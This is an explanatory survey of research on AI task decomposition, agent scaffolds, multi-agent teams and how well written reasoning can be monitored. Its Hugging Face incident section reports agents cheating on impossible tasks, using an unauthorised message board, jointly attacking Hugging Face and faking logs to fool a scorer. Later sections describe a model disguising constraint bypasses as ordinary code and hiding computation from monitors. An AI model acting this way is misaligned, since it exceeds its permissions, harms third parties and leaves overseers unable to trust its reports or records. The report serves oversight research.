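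### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for decomposition so far comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which describes MAKER, a system built to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

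MAKER gives each move to a new copy of a language model, which sees only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Several copies propose the same move independently, and voting continues until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

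P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is that number raised to the power of 1,048,575. With votes that are right 99% of the time, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no errors in the whole puzzle | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
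| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the lead from three to four votes takes a third more computation and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with an error rate of around 1 in 1,000 when it answered briefly. At that rate, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of three. The system used this lead and made every move correctly.

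The voting depends on small steps. If each copy had to produce 100 moves, two correct proposals would match only if all 100 moves matched, and at p = 0.99, 37% of proposals would be entirely correct. By the researchers' cost formula, this would roughly double the total cost. With 1,000 moves per copy, the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

The formula also assumes that the right answer is the most common one and that errors are independent. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, more voting makes the error more likely. Requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. MAKER had a mild form of this problem. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. The researchers reduced such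 clusters of errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

### From puzzles to open-ended work

MAKER's success does not show that open-ended work can be decomposed, because the researchers supplied the decomposition. Every prompt contained a complete strategy, and the only other information each copy needed was the positions of the disks and the last move, so small contexts were sufficient by design. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, which a short computer program could have produced, so they could estimate the error rate before the main run.

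Meyerson and colleagues similarly separate insight, such as devising a strategy, from execution. Apart from a preliminary experiment, they tested only execution. In that experiment, models proposed ways to split a problem and voted on the proposals. The results were promising on multiplying large numbers, another task with exact answers and well-known methods. The researchers leave open whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or have one that takes too many resources to find.

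The iron review would be difficult to run in this way. Two competent reviewers might ask different sub-questions and both be right, so their proposals would not match and their votes could not be added together. A program could use another model to judge whether two proposals mean the same thing, but that extra judgement may also be wrong. The reviewers might also share a mistaken belief about which trials are reliable, and voting would then reinforce it.

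The researchers argue that tiny tasks would make AI systems safer because each copy sees little, has little influence and has less opportunity to collude. This is plausible, and small tasks would also make each step easier to audit. But nobody could read a million steps, and agreement among copies of one model is not the same as human approval. Agent developers also split work to improve performance, but usually into much larger pieces that leave more to the model's judgement.

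### Judgements at the bottom of the tree

Every method in this family eventually reaches questions that a person, or a model the person trusts, must answer directly. Some are hard even when they are short. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied the question of which of two research proposals is better, which an automated safety researcher would face constantly.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each preference, Baig and colleagues checked whether researchers from the other pair agreed.

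Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences in which a researcher had strong confidence. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points between the scores. Its 92 comparisons have an estimated human agreement of 77%, so even on pairs selected for being clear, another expert would disagree about a quarter of the time.

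MAKER's formula gives a rough estimate of how many researchers it would take to overcome such disagreement. If one proposal is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability q, two researchers agree q² + (1 − q)² of the time. Agreement of 53% corresponds to a q of about 0.62. Choosing correctly with 99% confidence would then require a lead of ten votes, which would take about 40 researchers on average for one comparison. Real researchers share training and assumptions, so 40 of them would probably provide less information than 40 independent ones. Discussion seems to require less effort than voting, since some disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, but it gives up the independence that factored cognition relies on.

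Models did worse than people. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preference 60% of the time at its highest effort level and 48% at its lowest. Almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Some changed their estimated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although judges were instructed not to focus on this. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

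A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might well improve both sides' judgments. But decomposition is supposed to produce questions small enough to answer quickly, so a question that needs an hour of reading is poorly suited to be one of the final parts.

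Models do much better when an experiment can supply the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to choose what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best human attempts with less than half the computation and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The computation estimate is imprecise, but the model was more efficient than the best human attempts even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient.

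The two benchmarks measure different skills. TasteVal fixes the research problem and scores the results, while TASTE tests judgements of whether a proposal is worth pursuing, made before anyone has results. An automated researcher would need both skills. Partly for safety, Anthropic gave its automated alignment researchers problems that an objective benchmark can score. It cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is more dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement may let its errors through.

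## Are hand-designed agent workflows being absorbed into the models?

Models are taking over one part of agent workflows, which is deciding how to divide a job. In software engineering, a simple loop in which the model plans its own work now seems to do about as well as more elaborate programs. Fixed stages still help on some other tasks, and the tools and permissions a scaffold provides stay outside the model however capable it becomes.

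### Three parts of a scaffold

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug that makes its online shop charge some customers twice. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold runs it in a loop. The scaffold gives the model the bug report and runs the command the model writes. It then adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next command, repeating these steps until the model writes that it has finished.

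The scaffold gives the agent tools, such as a terminal, web search and notes from earlier sessions. It also sets limits and permissions. For example, the agent might have a fixed budget, work on a copy of the shop's code and need a person's approval before releasing the fix. The scaffold may also divide the work into fixed steps, with one model call to find the faulty file, another to write a repair and a third to review it.

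Only the fixed division of the work resembles a linguistic pipeline. Like a parse tree, it reflects an engineer's view of which intermediate results will be useful, and a model that has learned a better method may not need it. The model still needs the tools, because it can only predict whether the repaired shop will pass its tests until a computer runs them. A model can learn to request permission before releasing a fix, but the safeguard then depends on the model's good behaviour rather than on a program the model can't change.

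A single component can do two of these jobs. A reviewing stage divides the work, but it also acts as a permission check if the scaffold blocks any repair the reviewer rejects. A stronger model might write good repairs without the review, but the company might still want to be able to block them.

### From fixed stages to simple loops

End-to-end training should do well in coding, since a developer can often score the result by running tests. In 2024, a bug-fixing system called Agentless used a fixed sequence of stages, so the model never decided what to do next. The system found the code to change, wrote several candidate repairs and chose among them with the help of tests. In 2025, mini-SWE-agent instead used a short program that gives the model a terminal and lets it choose every command.

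The program around a model used to make a large difference in this field. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. The model solved 33% of the problems when researchers made little effort to improve its performance, and 62.2% when they made a large effort. That effort can include better prompts and tools, so the gap doesn't measure the value of fixed stages alone.

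SWE-bench Verified can no longer settle the question for current models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, uses a different set of tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete about half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether commercial coding scaffolds lengthen that horizon compared with METR's own general-purpose ones.

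METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Its other scaffold, Triframe, divides the work of choosing each action among copies of the model. One copy gives advice, several propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, while Claude Code is a loop in which the model can choose to start subagents. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each company tuned its product for its own models.

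This tuning made no clear difference. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

The test may be a little unfair to the products, because people normally check on them as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Claude Code's instructions to keep a to-do list may also have backfired in one run, when Opus 4.5 reached the last of four planned steps, found that its solution was not very good and submitted it anyway.

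METR's comparison is better evidence against elaborate scaffolds in general than against fixed stages in particular. The scaffolds differ in their instructions and tools as well as in how they divide the work, and of the two scaffolds compared for GPT-5, METR's Triframe divided the work more rigidly. Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, the simplest loop, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

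### Tasks on which structure still helps

Starace found much larger effects on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The experiment compared three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

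On the harder questions, results for Anthropic's stronger models contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for the more capable Opus 4.7, with ReAct the worst for both. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. With the structured scaffolds, models also recovered more often from mistakes partway through a task and made fewer tool calls.

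Those Claude figures exclude attempts that a software fault broke, most of which used the structured scaffolds. Counting these attempts as failures halves the gap for Opus to 14 points. Two features of the design also make the benefit of fixed stages uncertain. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, so a planning stage may have supplied thinking that the models would normally do themselves. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools.

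Explicit stages also use more tokens. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of splitting tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. A scaffold that first planned a network of subtasks and then ran them in separate calls averaged 69.4 across the benchmarks, compared with 65.7 for an ordinary chain of thought, but it used about four times as many tokens. Most of its advantage came from writing tasks, and it scored slightly lower on competition mathematics (48.0 against 50.1).

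Liu and colleagues also varied the sizes of the planning and executing models. On mathematics problems, a larger executing model improved accuracy much more than a larger planning model did, so doing the steps well mattered more there than having a better plan.

### Dividing the work among agents

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends parts of a question to other agents that search in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests, and that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had been sceptical of using several agents where one good prompt might do, but wrote that Anthropic's account had changed his mind.

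Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued the same month against building such systems. It objected that agents working in parallel make conflicting decisions because none has the full context of what the others are doing. The two companies partly agreed. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, Anthropic's approach suits questions that divide into separate strands and works less well for closely connected tasks such as coding. Several agents could search for different iron trials without consulting one another, but two agents repairing the same payment code could easily undo each other's work.

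Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) later measured this dependence on the task in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and design, and gave each team about the same total computation as the single agent. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent on five of the benchmarks.

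| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Making items in a Minecraft-like game | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with the best team, and in the game it fell from 56.8% with one agent to 17.0% with the worst team.

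Dividing a task can make it harder, as happened in the game. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks on a grid and crafted the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about this three-step job. In financial analysis, a team could investigate several sources at once, while a single agent had to work through them one after another.

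Teams also lose information in much the way linguistic pipelines did. Their members must compress information into messages, whereas a single agent keeps its whole history in one record. By an estimate from records of the agents' work, unchecked teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the work before combining it. The effect on final results was much smaller. The teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

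Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds, better models will make teams counterproductive on more of today's tasks, although people will also give the models harder ones. The threshold is approximate. The statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance, and the bug-fixing results rest on 20 problems for each combination. The study also held computation constant, so a customer willing to pay for many more tokens may still get better research from a team.

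### Letting the model choose the parts

*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use extra computation when a model answers, sorts decompositions by whether people or the model choose the subtasks. When people fix the subtasks in advance, the model uses no computation on planning and its behaviour varies less. The designer can also add checks for weaknesses the model may not recognise in itself, such as a step that screens for unsafe output. But the same subtasks have to serve every input. A model that chooses its own subtasks can adapt them to each input, though it may leave out a necessary step or add irrelevant ones. In a common compromise, people write the outline and the model fills in the details.

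In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) leave nearly all of the decomposition to the model. Their scaffold stores a long input in a programming environment and gives the model only the input's length, its opening and a way to access the rest. The model writes code to search or split the input, and the code can call another copy of the model on each piece. For example, to count how many of 1,000 questions are about a place, the model could write a loop that sends batches of questions to copies of itself for labelling and then tallies the labels.

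The table gives scores for GPT-5 on four tasks with long inputs, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the copies.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code but no copies | With code and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a collection of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Combining information from a whole list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.5 |
| Comparing pairs of entries in a list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

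On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from letting the model search the input with code, which is a form of tool use. Some or all of these inputs were too long for GPT-5 to read directly. Dividing the work among copies helped more on the last two tasks, where the answer depended on nearly every entry. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, scored higher on the first two tasks without copies than with them (66.0 vs. 56.0 and 46.0 vs. 44.7). On short inputs, GPT-5 did slightly better without this kind of scaffold.

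The most complicated decompositions Zhang and colleagues saw from the models were cutting the input into equal pieces and searching it for keywords. But models can learn to decompose tasks better. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 records of Qwen3-Coder using the scaffold on unrelated tasks, its score for answering questions from documents rose from 2 to 14, and its score for combining information from a list rose from 24 to 32. In this case, the ability to decompose a task moved from the scaffold's instructions into the model's weights, while the programming environment stayed in the scaffold.

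For an overseer, a program written by the model has the advantage over a chain of thought that the computer runs it. The code therefore accurately records which pieces of the input went to which copies of the model, and editing a line changes what happens. It doesn't show why the model chose that split or how each copy reached its answer. The model also writes a new program for every job, whereas an engineer can inspect a fixed workflow once and reuse it.

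The programs may not stay this simple. The small model learned by imitating readable code, but a developer could train it on final answers alone. That training would not favour splits that a person could follow, unless simple splits also happened to work best.

### The argument for putting agency in the scaffold

Some people who work on AI safety see another reason to prefer scaffolds. Training a whole agent on its results may select for goals that exist only in the network's weights, where nobody can read them. A scaffold can instead state the goal in words, prompt a model for a plan and pass each step to a separate model call. People can then read the plan as the system makes it and change the goal by editing a sentence.

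On this view, developers should train models for local qualities such as accuracy and honesty, but not train a complete agent to get results in the world. Like MONA, this approach tries to avoid rewarding a model for long plans that its overseers do not understand. Even then, overseers get only partial transparency, because the network behind each step remains opaque.

Developers have mostly not built agents this way. OpenAI trained its deep research agent end to end, and companies have strong reasons to do the same with coding agents. If a model acquires its own goals in training, the plan it writes for the scaffold may no longer reveal them. Training may also teach the stages to pass hidden information to one another, as ordinary training did in the loan experiment.

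Defenders of the approach reply that readable scaffolds can also use more computation. Developers could have language models propose many scaffolds and search only among those that people can follow. This might be efficient, because models have learned a great deal from human writing about how people organise work. Developers would still have to reject any unreadable scaffold that scored higher.

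### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files to it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

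Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for a way to cheat. They wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions to check how they had obtained the answer. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The agents developed a division of labour that no engineer had designed. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it wrote in its reasoning. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. The agents adopted words for pausing or vetoing an action, and some recruited others for experiments that were likely to ruin the recruit's own task. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned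 in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this, but the investigators' terms did not allow them to look into it.

This incident does not directly test the argument for scaffolds, which concerns agents whose goals come from readable instructions, whereas these agents had acquired much of their skill and persistence in training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The scaffold supplied a task, some tools and a set of limits, and the agents got around the limits. Anyone who relied on the intended design to understand the system would have pictured thousands of agents working alone.

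Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Such a record helps only if someone reads it in time, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that before the investigation, people had thought only one or two agents were involved.

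Reading the record afterwards was also difficult. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent six days at OpenAI. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they overlooked data, reported differences that did not exist and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an action involving stolen credentials was malicious. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

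In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show a false result or a command other than the one that ran. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, a log of actions is supposed to be the part of an agent's record that does not depend on the agent's honesty, and that holds only if the agent cannot reach the program that writes the log.

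The investigators could still use the transcripts to reconstruct who had organised what, because the agents in their collection were, by their estimate, responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They based this estimate on a random sample of 100 messages from the board, looking for the action that had posted each one. Their account is also limited because OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, and because they had agreed with the company to address only seven questions. They state that the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

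A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, raised a problem that more frank reasoning would not solve. An employee who handles alerts from hundreds of agents will probably read summaries of summaries, and a group of agents may coordinate without any single transcript showing it. The employee would be much like the judges in Ought's film-review experiment, who could not notice a flaw outside the step in front of them. To catch such a group early, a monitor would have to compare many agents' records while the agents were still running, and at this scale the monitor would almost certainly be another model.

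## Does written reasoning stay informative as models grow more capable?

Written reasoning became less informative in 2026 in at least one leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, mostly because Astra writes less of it. When Astra does reason at length, a monitor can learn about as much from the text as it could from the previous model's on most, though not all, of OpenAI's tests. METR's investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face partly because the agents had written down what they were doing and why. If the agents had planned the attack without writing, the investigators would have had little evidence beyond the agents' actions.

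### Why hard problems end up in text

A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and then produces one token. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can do before producing that token. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

Writing does lengthen it. The model reads its latest token back in at the bottom of the stack, so a result that took every layer to compute can become the starting point for another pass. If a network with L layers writes T tokens of reasoning before its answer, the longest chain of dependent steps is about

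L × (T + 1)

A 100-layer network that answers immediately computes in 100 sequential steps. If it first writes 50 tokens, it can use up to 5,100. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as text, and each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits.

In the iron review, a model might recognise a randomised trial in a single pass. Comparing a dozen trials with different doses, patients and outcomes probably takes more steps than one pass allows, so the model has to write down some intermediate results.

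The argument does not guarantee that a person could read those words. A model could carry out the real computation in a private shorthand, which would be faithful but not legible. The argument also does not apply to problems easy enough for the model to solve in one pass, because the model can then write a clear explanation that has nothing to do with how it got the answer. Which problems are that easy varies from model to model.

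Dhoot, a researcher on the Second Look Fellowship, repeated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues and found this difference between easy and hard problems in eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required real computation, they wrote the computation out. An overseer could therefore expect to see a model decode a complicated hint, but might find no trace of a simple hint that decided the answer.

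### The 2025 position paper

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning gives overseers an unusual opportunity, because many of the risks from advanced agents come from the difficulty of seeing how they work. They distinguished a model's need to reason in writing, which arises because it can do only a limited amount of serial computation without it, from its tendency to reason in writing even when it doesn't need to. The paper's endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

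Korbak and colleagues recommended investing in written reasoning alongside existing safety methods, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak gave several reasons why written reasoning might not stay informative. Extensive reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English, and some models already use words in idiosyncratic ways. Developers could also train the reasoning to look nice. In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues had also warned about pressure on outputs that spreads to the reasoning, and about new architectures that reason without text.

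These dangers affect legibility and faithfulness differently. A model that drifts into odd vocabulary may still be writing down the computation it uses, and a monitor might learn to interpret that vocabulary. Training reasoning to look nice could make it easier to read but less accurate. A new architecture could move important steps out of the text while leaving the rest readable and true.

### OpenAI's first measurements

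In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure how informative written reasoning was. In each, one model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. The evaluations are of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
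- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

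g-mean² = (share of real cases it catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

Intervention tests come closest to measuring faithfulness, since they check whether the text reveals something that influenced the answer. None of the tests directly measures legibility to people. The monitor is another language model, so it might do well on text that a person would struggle to follow.

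Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that read only actions and outputs in almost every setting. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and giving the monitor more computation helped more when it could see the reasoning. The main exception was Scruples, where monitorability was very low. Scruples tests whether a monitor can recognise reasoning influenced by a wish to please the user.

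OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little. The company cautioned that these were only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

The researchers could sometimes recover more information by asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This helped the monitor most when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the reply and not the new reasoning that preceded it, so the reasoning was more informative than the reply.

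### The monitorability tax

A larger network does more computation per token, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems, and tested it at several levels of reasoning effort.

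OpenAI found that a small model with a lot of written reasoning could nearly match a large model with little, and was easier to monitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model answers a question after writing 500 tokens. A smaller model uses a fifth as much computation per token but needs 5,000 tokens to do almost as well. It uses twice as much computation in total and makes a few more mistakes, but the monitor gets ten times as much text. The extra computation and the lost accuracy are the monitorability tax. The smaller model may also take longer, which OpenAI did not account for.

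The experiment gives only a rough estimate of the tax. OpenAI trained each model once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. OpenAI also tested the models on subjects similar to those they were trained on, so the smaller models might compare less favourably with the larger ones on unfamiliar subjects. The exchange is possible only where a smaller model can match a larger one by writing more, which may not be true of the hardest tasks.

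Model size also has more than one effect. OpenAI noted that small models may be worse at using written reasoning, which could make them harder to monitor in other ways. Its finding applies to models of about equal capability, so it does not mean that a larger model's reasoning is always less informative when both models reason at length.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared the two models using the December evaluations with a few additions. In the tests reported below, the researchers did nothing to encourage Astra to avoid detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor.

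| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Less monitorable at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote nothing or almost nothing before answering, and what it wrote often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI set both models to medium effort, Astra wrote much less and scored lower in almost every environment. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length.

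For an overseer, the comparison at equal effort is more realistic, because people choose an effort setting and then read whatever the model writes. The comparison at equal length suggests a partial remedy. A developer could run Astra at a higher effort setting to get more text, with the extra computing time as the monitorability tax.

More text would not fix everything. Monitorability was still lower at longer lengths in two environments, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions that included a patient's opinion. The researchers' changes shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning was legible and unfaithful, giving a justification that seemed independent of those changes. The health test closely resembles the iron review that was swayed by a hopeful phrase.

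On coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary modular programming, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI thought this was not necessarily deliberate but fitted an increase in motivated reasoning. A reader could have failed to recognise the workaround even though it was in the text.

The improvement in monitoring actions should count to some extent, since the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute defines monitorability broadly enough to include actions, outputs and any other available evidence. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But on another, Astra scored better because it hid confidential figures more clumsily than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and some of the other gains reflected the monitor's mistakes. Also, if an agent does poor safety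 research, its actions alone may not show whether it failed or held back on purpose.

### Recurrent depth

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. A network with this design sends the output of some layers back through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If a network has 100 layers and runs the middle 60 four times, it performs 40 + (4 × 60) = 280 sequential steps per token instead of 100, without storing more layers or writing more words.

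In the loop, results return to earlier layers as long lists of numbers, which can carry far more than the 17 bits in a token and don't appear in the text a monitor reads. This weakens the argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard problems. Writing still helps, since the same looped network could reach 280 × 51 = 14,280 steps if it wrote 50 tokens first.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their statement confirms that the technique is used to some extent, but doesn't specify how many times the layers repeat, which determines how much extra computation can happen unseen. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

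A looped model could write clear English while doing more of the computation that determines its answer inside the loop. So besides keeping the written reasoning legible, an overseer would need to test whether it still reflects that computation.

The dispute was partly between people who had agreed a year earlier. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which called for developers to report changes of this kind.

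### Forty minutes without writing

To measure how much a model can do without written reasoning, researchers can prevent it from writing any. When OpenAI did this, Astra completed far more tasks than earlier models. Some tasks required the model to answer immediately with a number, so it could not write its reasoning in the answer or a tool call instead.

AISI found a similar jump when it tested models before their release. Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. The increase is nearly sevenfold, though OpenAI describes it as roughly an order of magnitude. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*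 (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The minutes measure how hard a problem is for a student, not how long Astra took. They also don't apply easily to other kinds of work. A competition problem fits in a paragraph and has a short answer, but an agent that spends 40 minutes fixing a payment system must open files and run tests, which leaves a record even if the agent writes no reasoning.

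OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning turned off, but the ability matters even when reasoning is on, because a model that can solve a problem internally can write a brief or misleading account of it. The 40-minute figure is therefore a rough measure of how much the text could leave out, but not of how often it does. Experiments like Dhoot's may also turn out differently with Astra, since a hint that earlier models had to work out in writing could be simple enough for Astra to use without writing out the steps.

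### Causes of the decline

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how different stages of development affect monitorability. It used two indirect measures: what a model can do without written reasoning, and controllability, which is the model's ability to shape that reasoning on request. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

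The study measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If p is always 1/2, the perplexity is 2.

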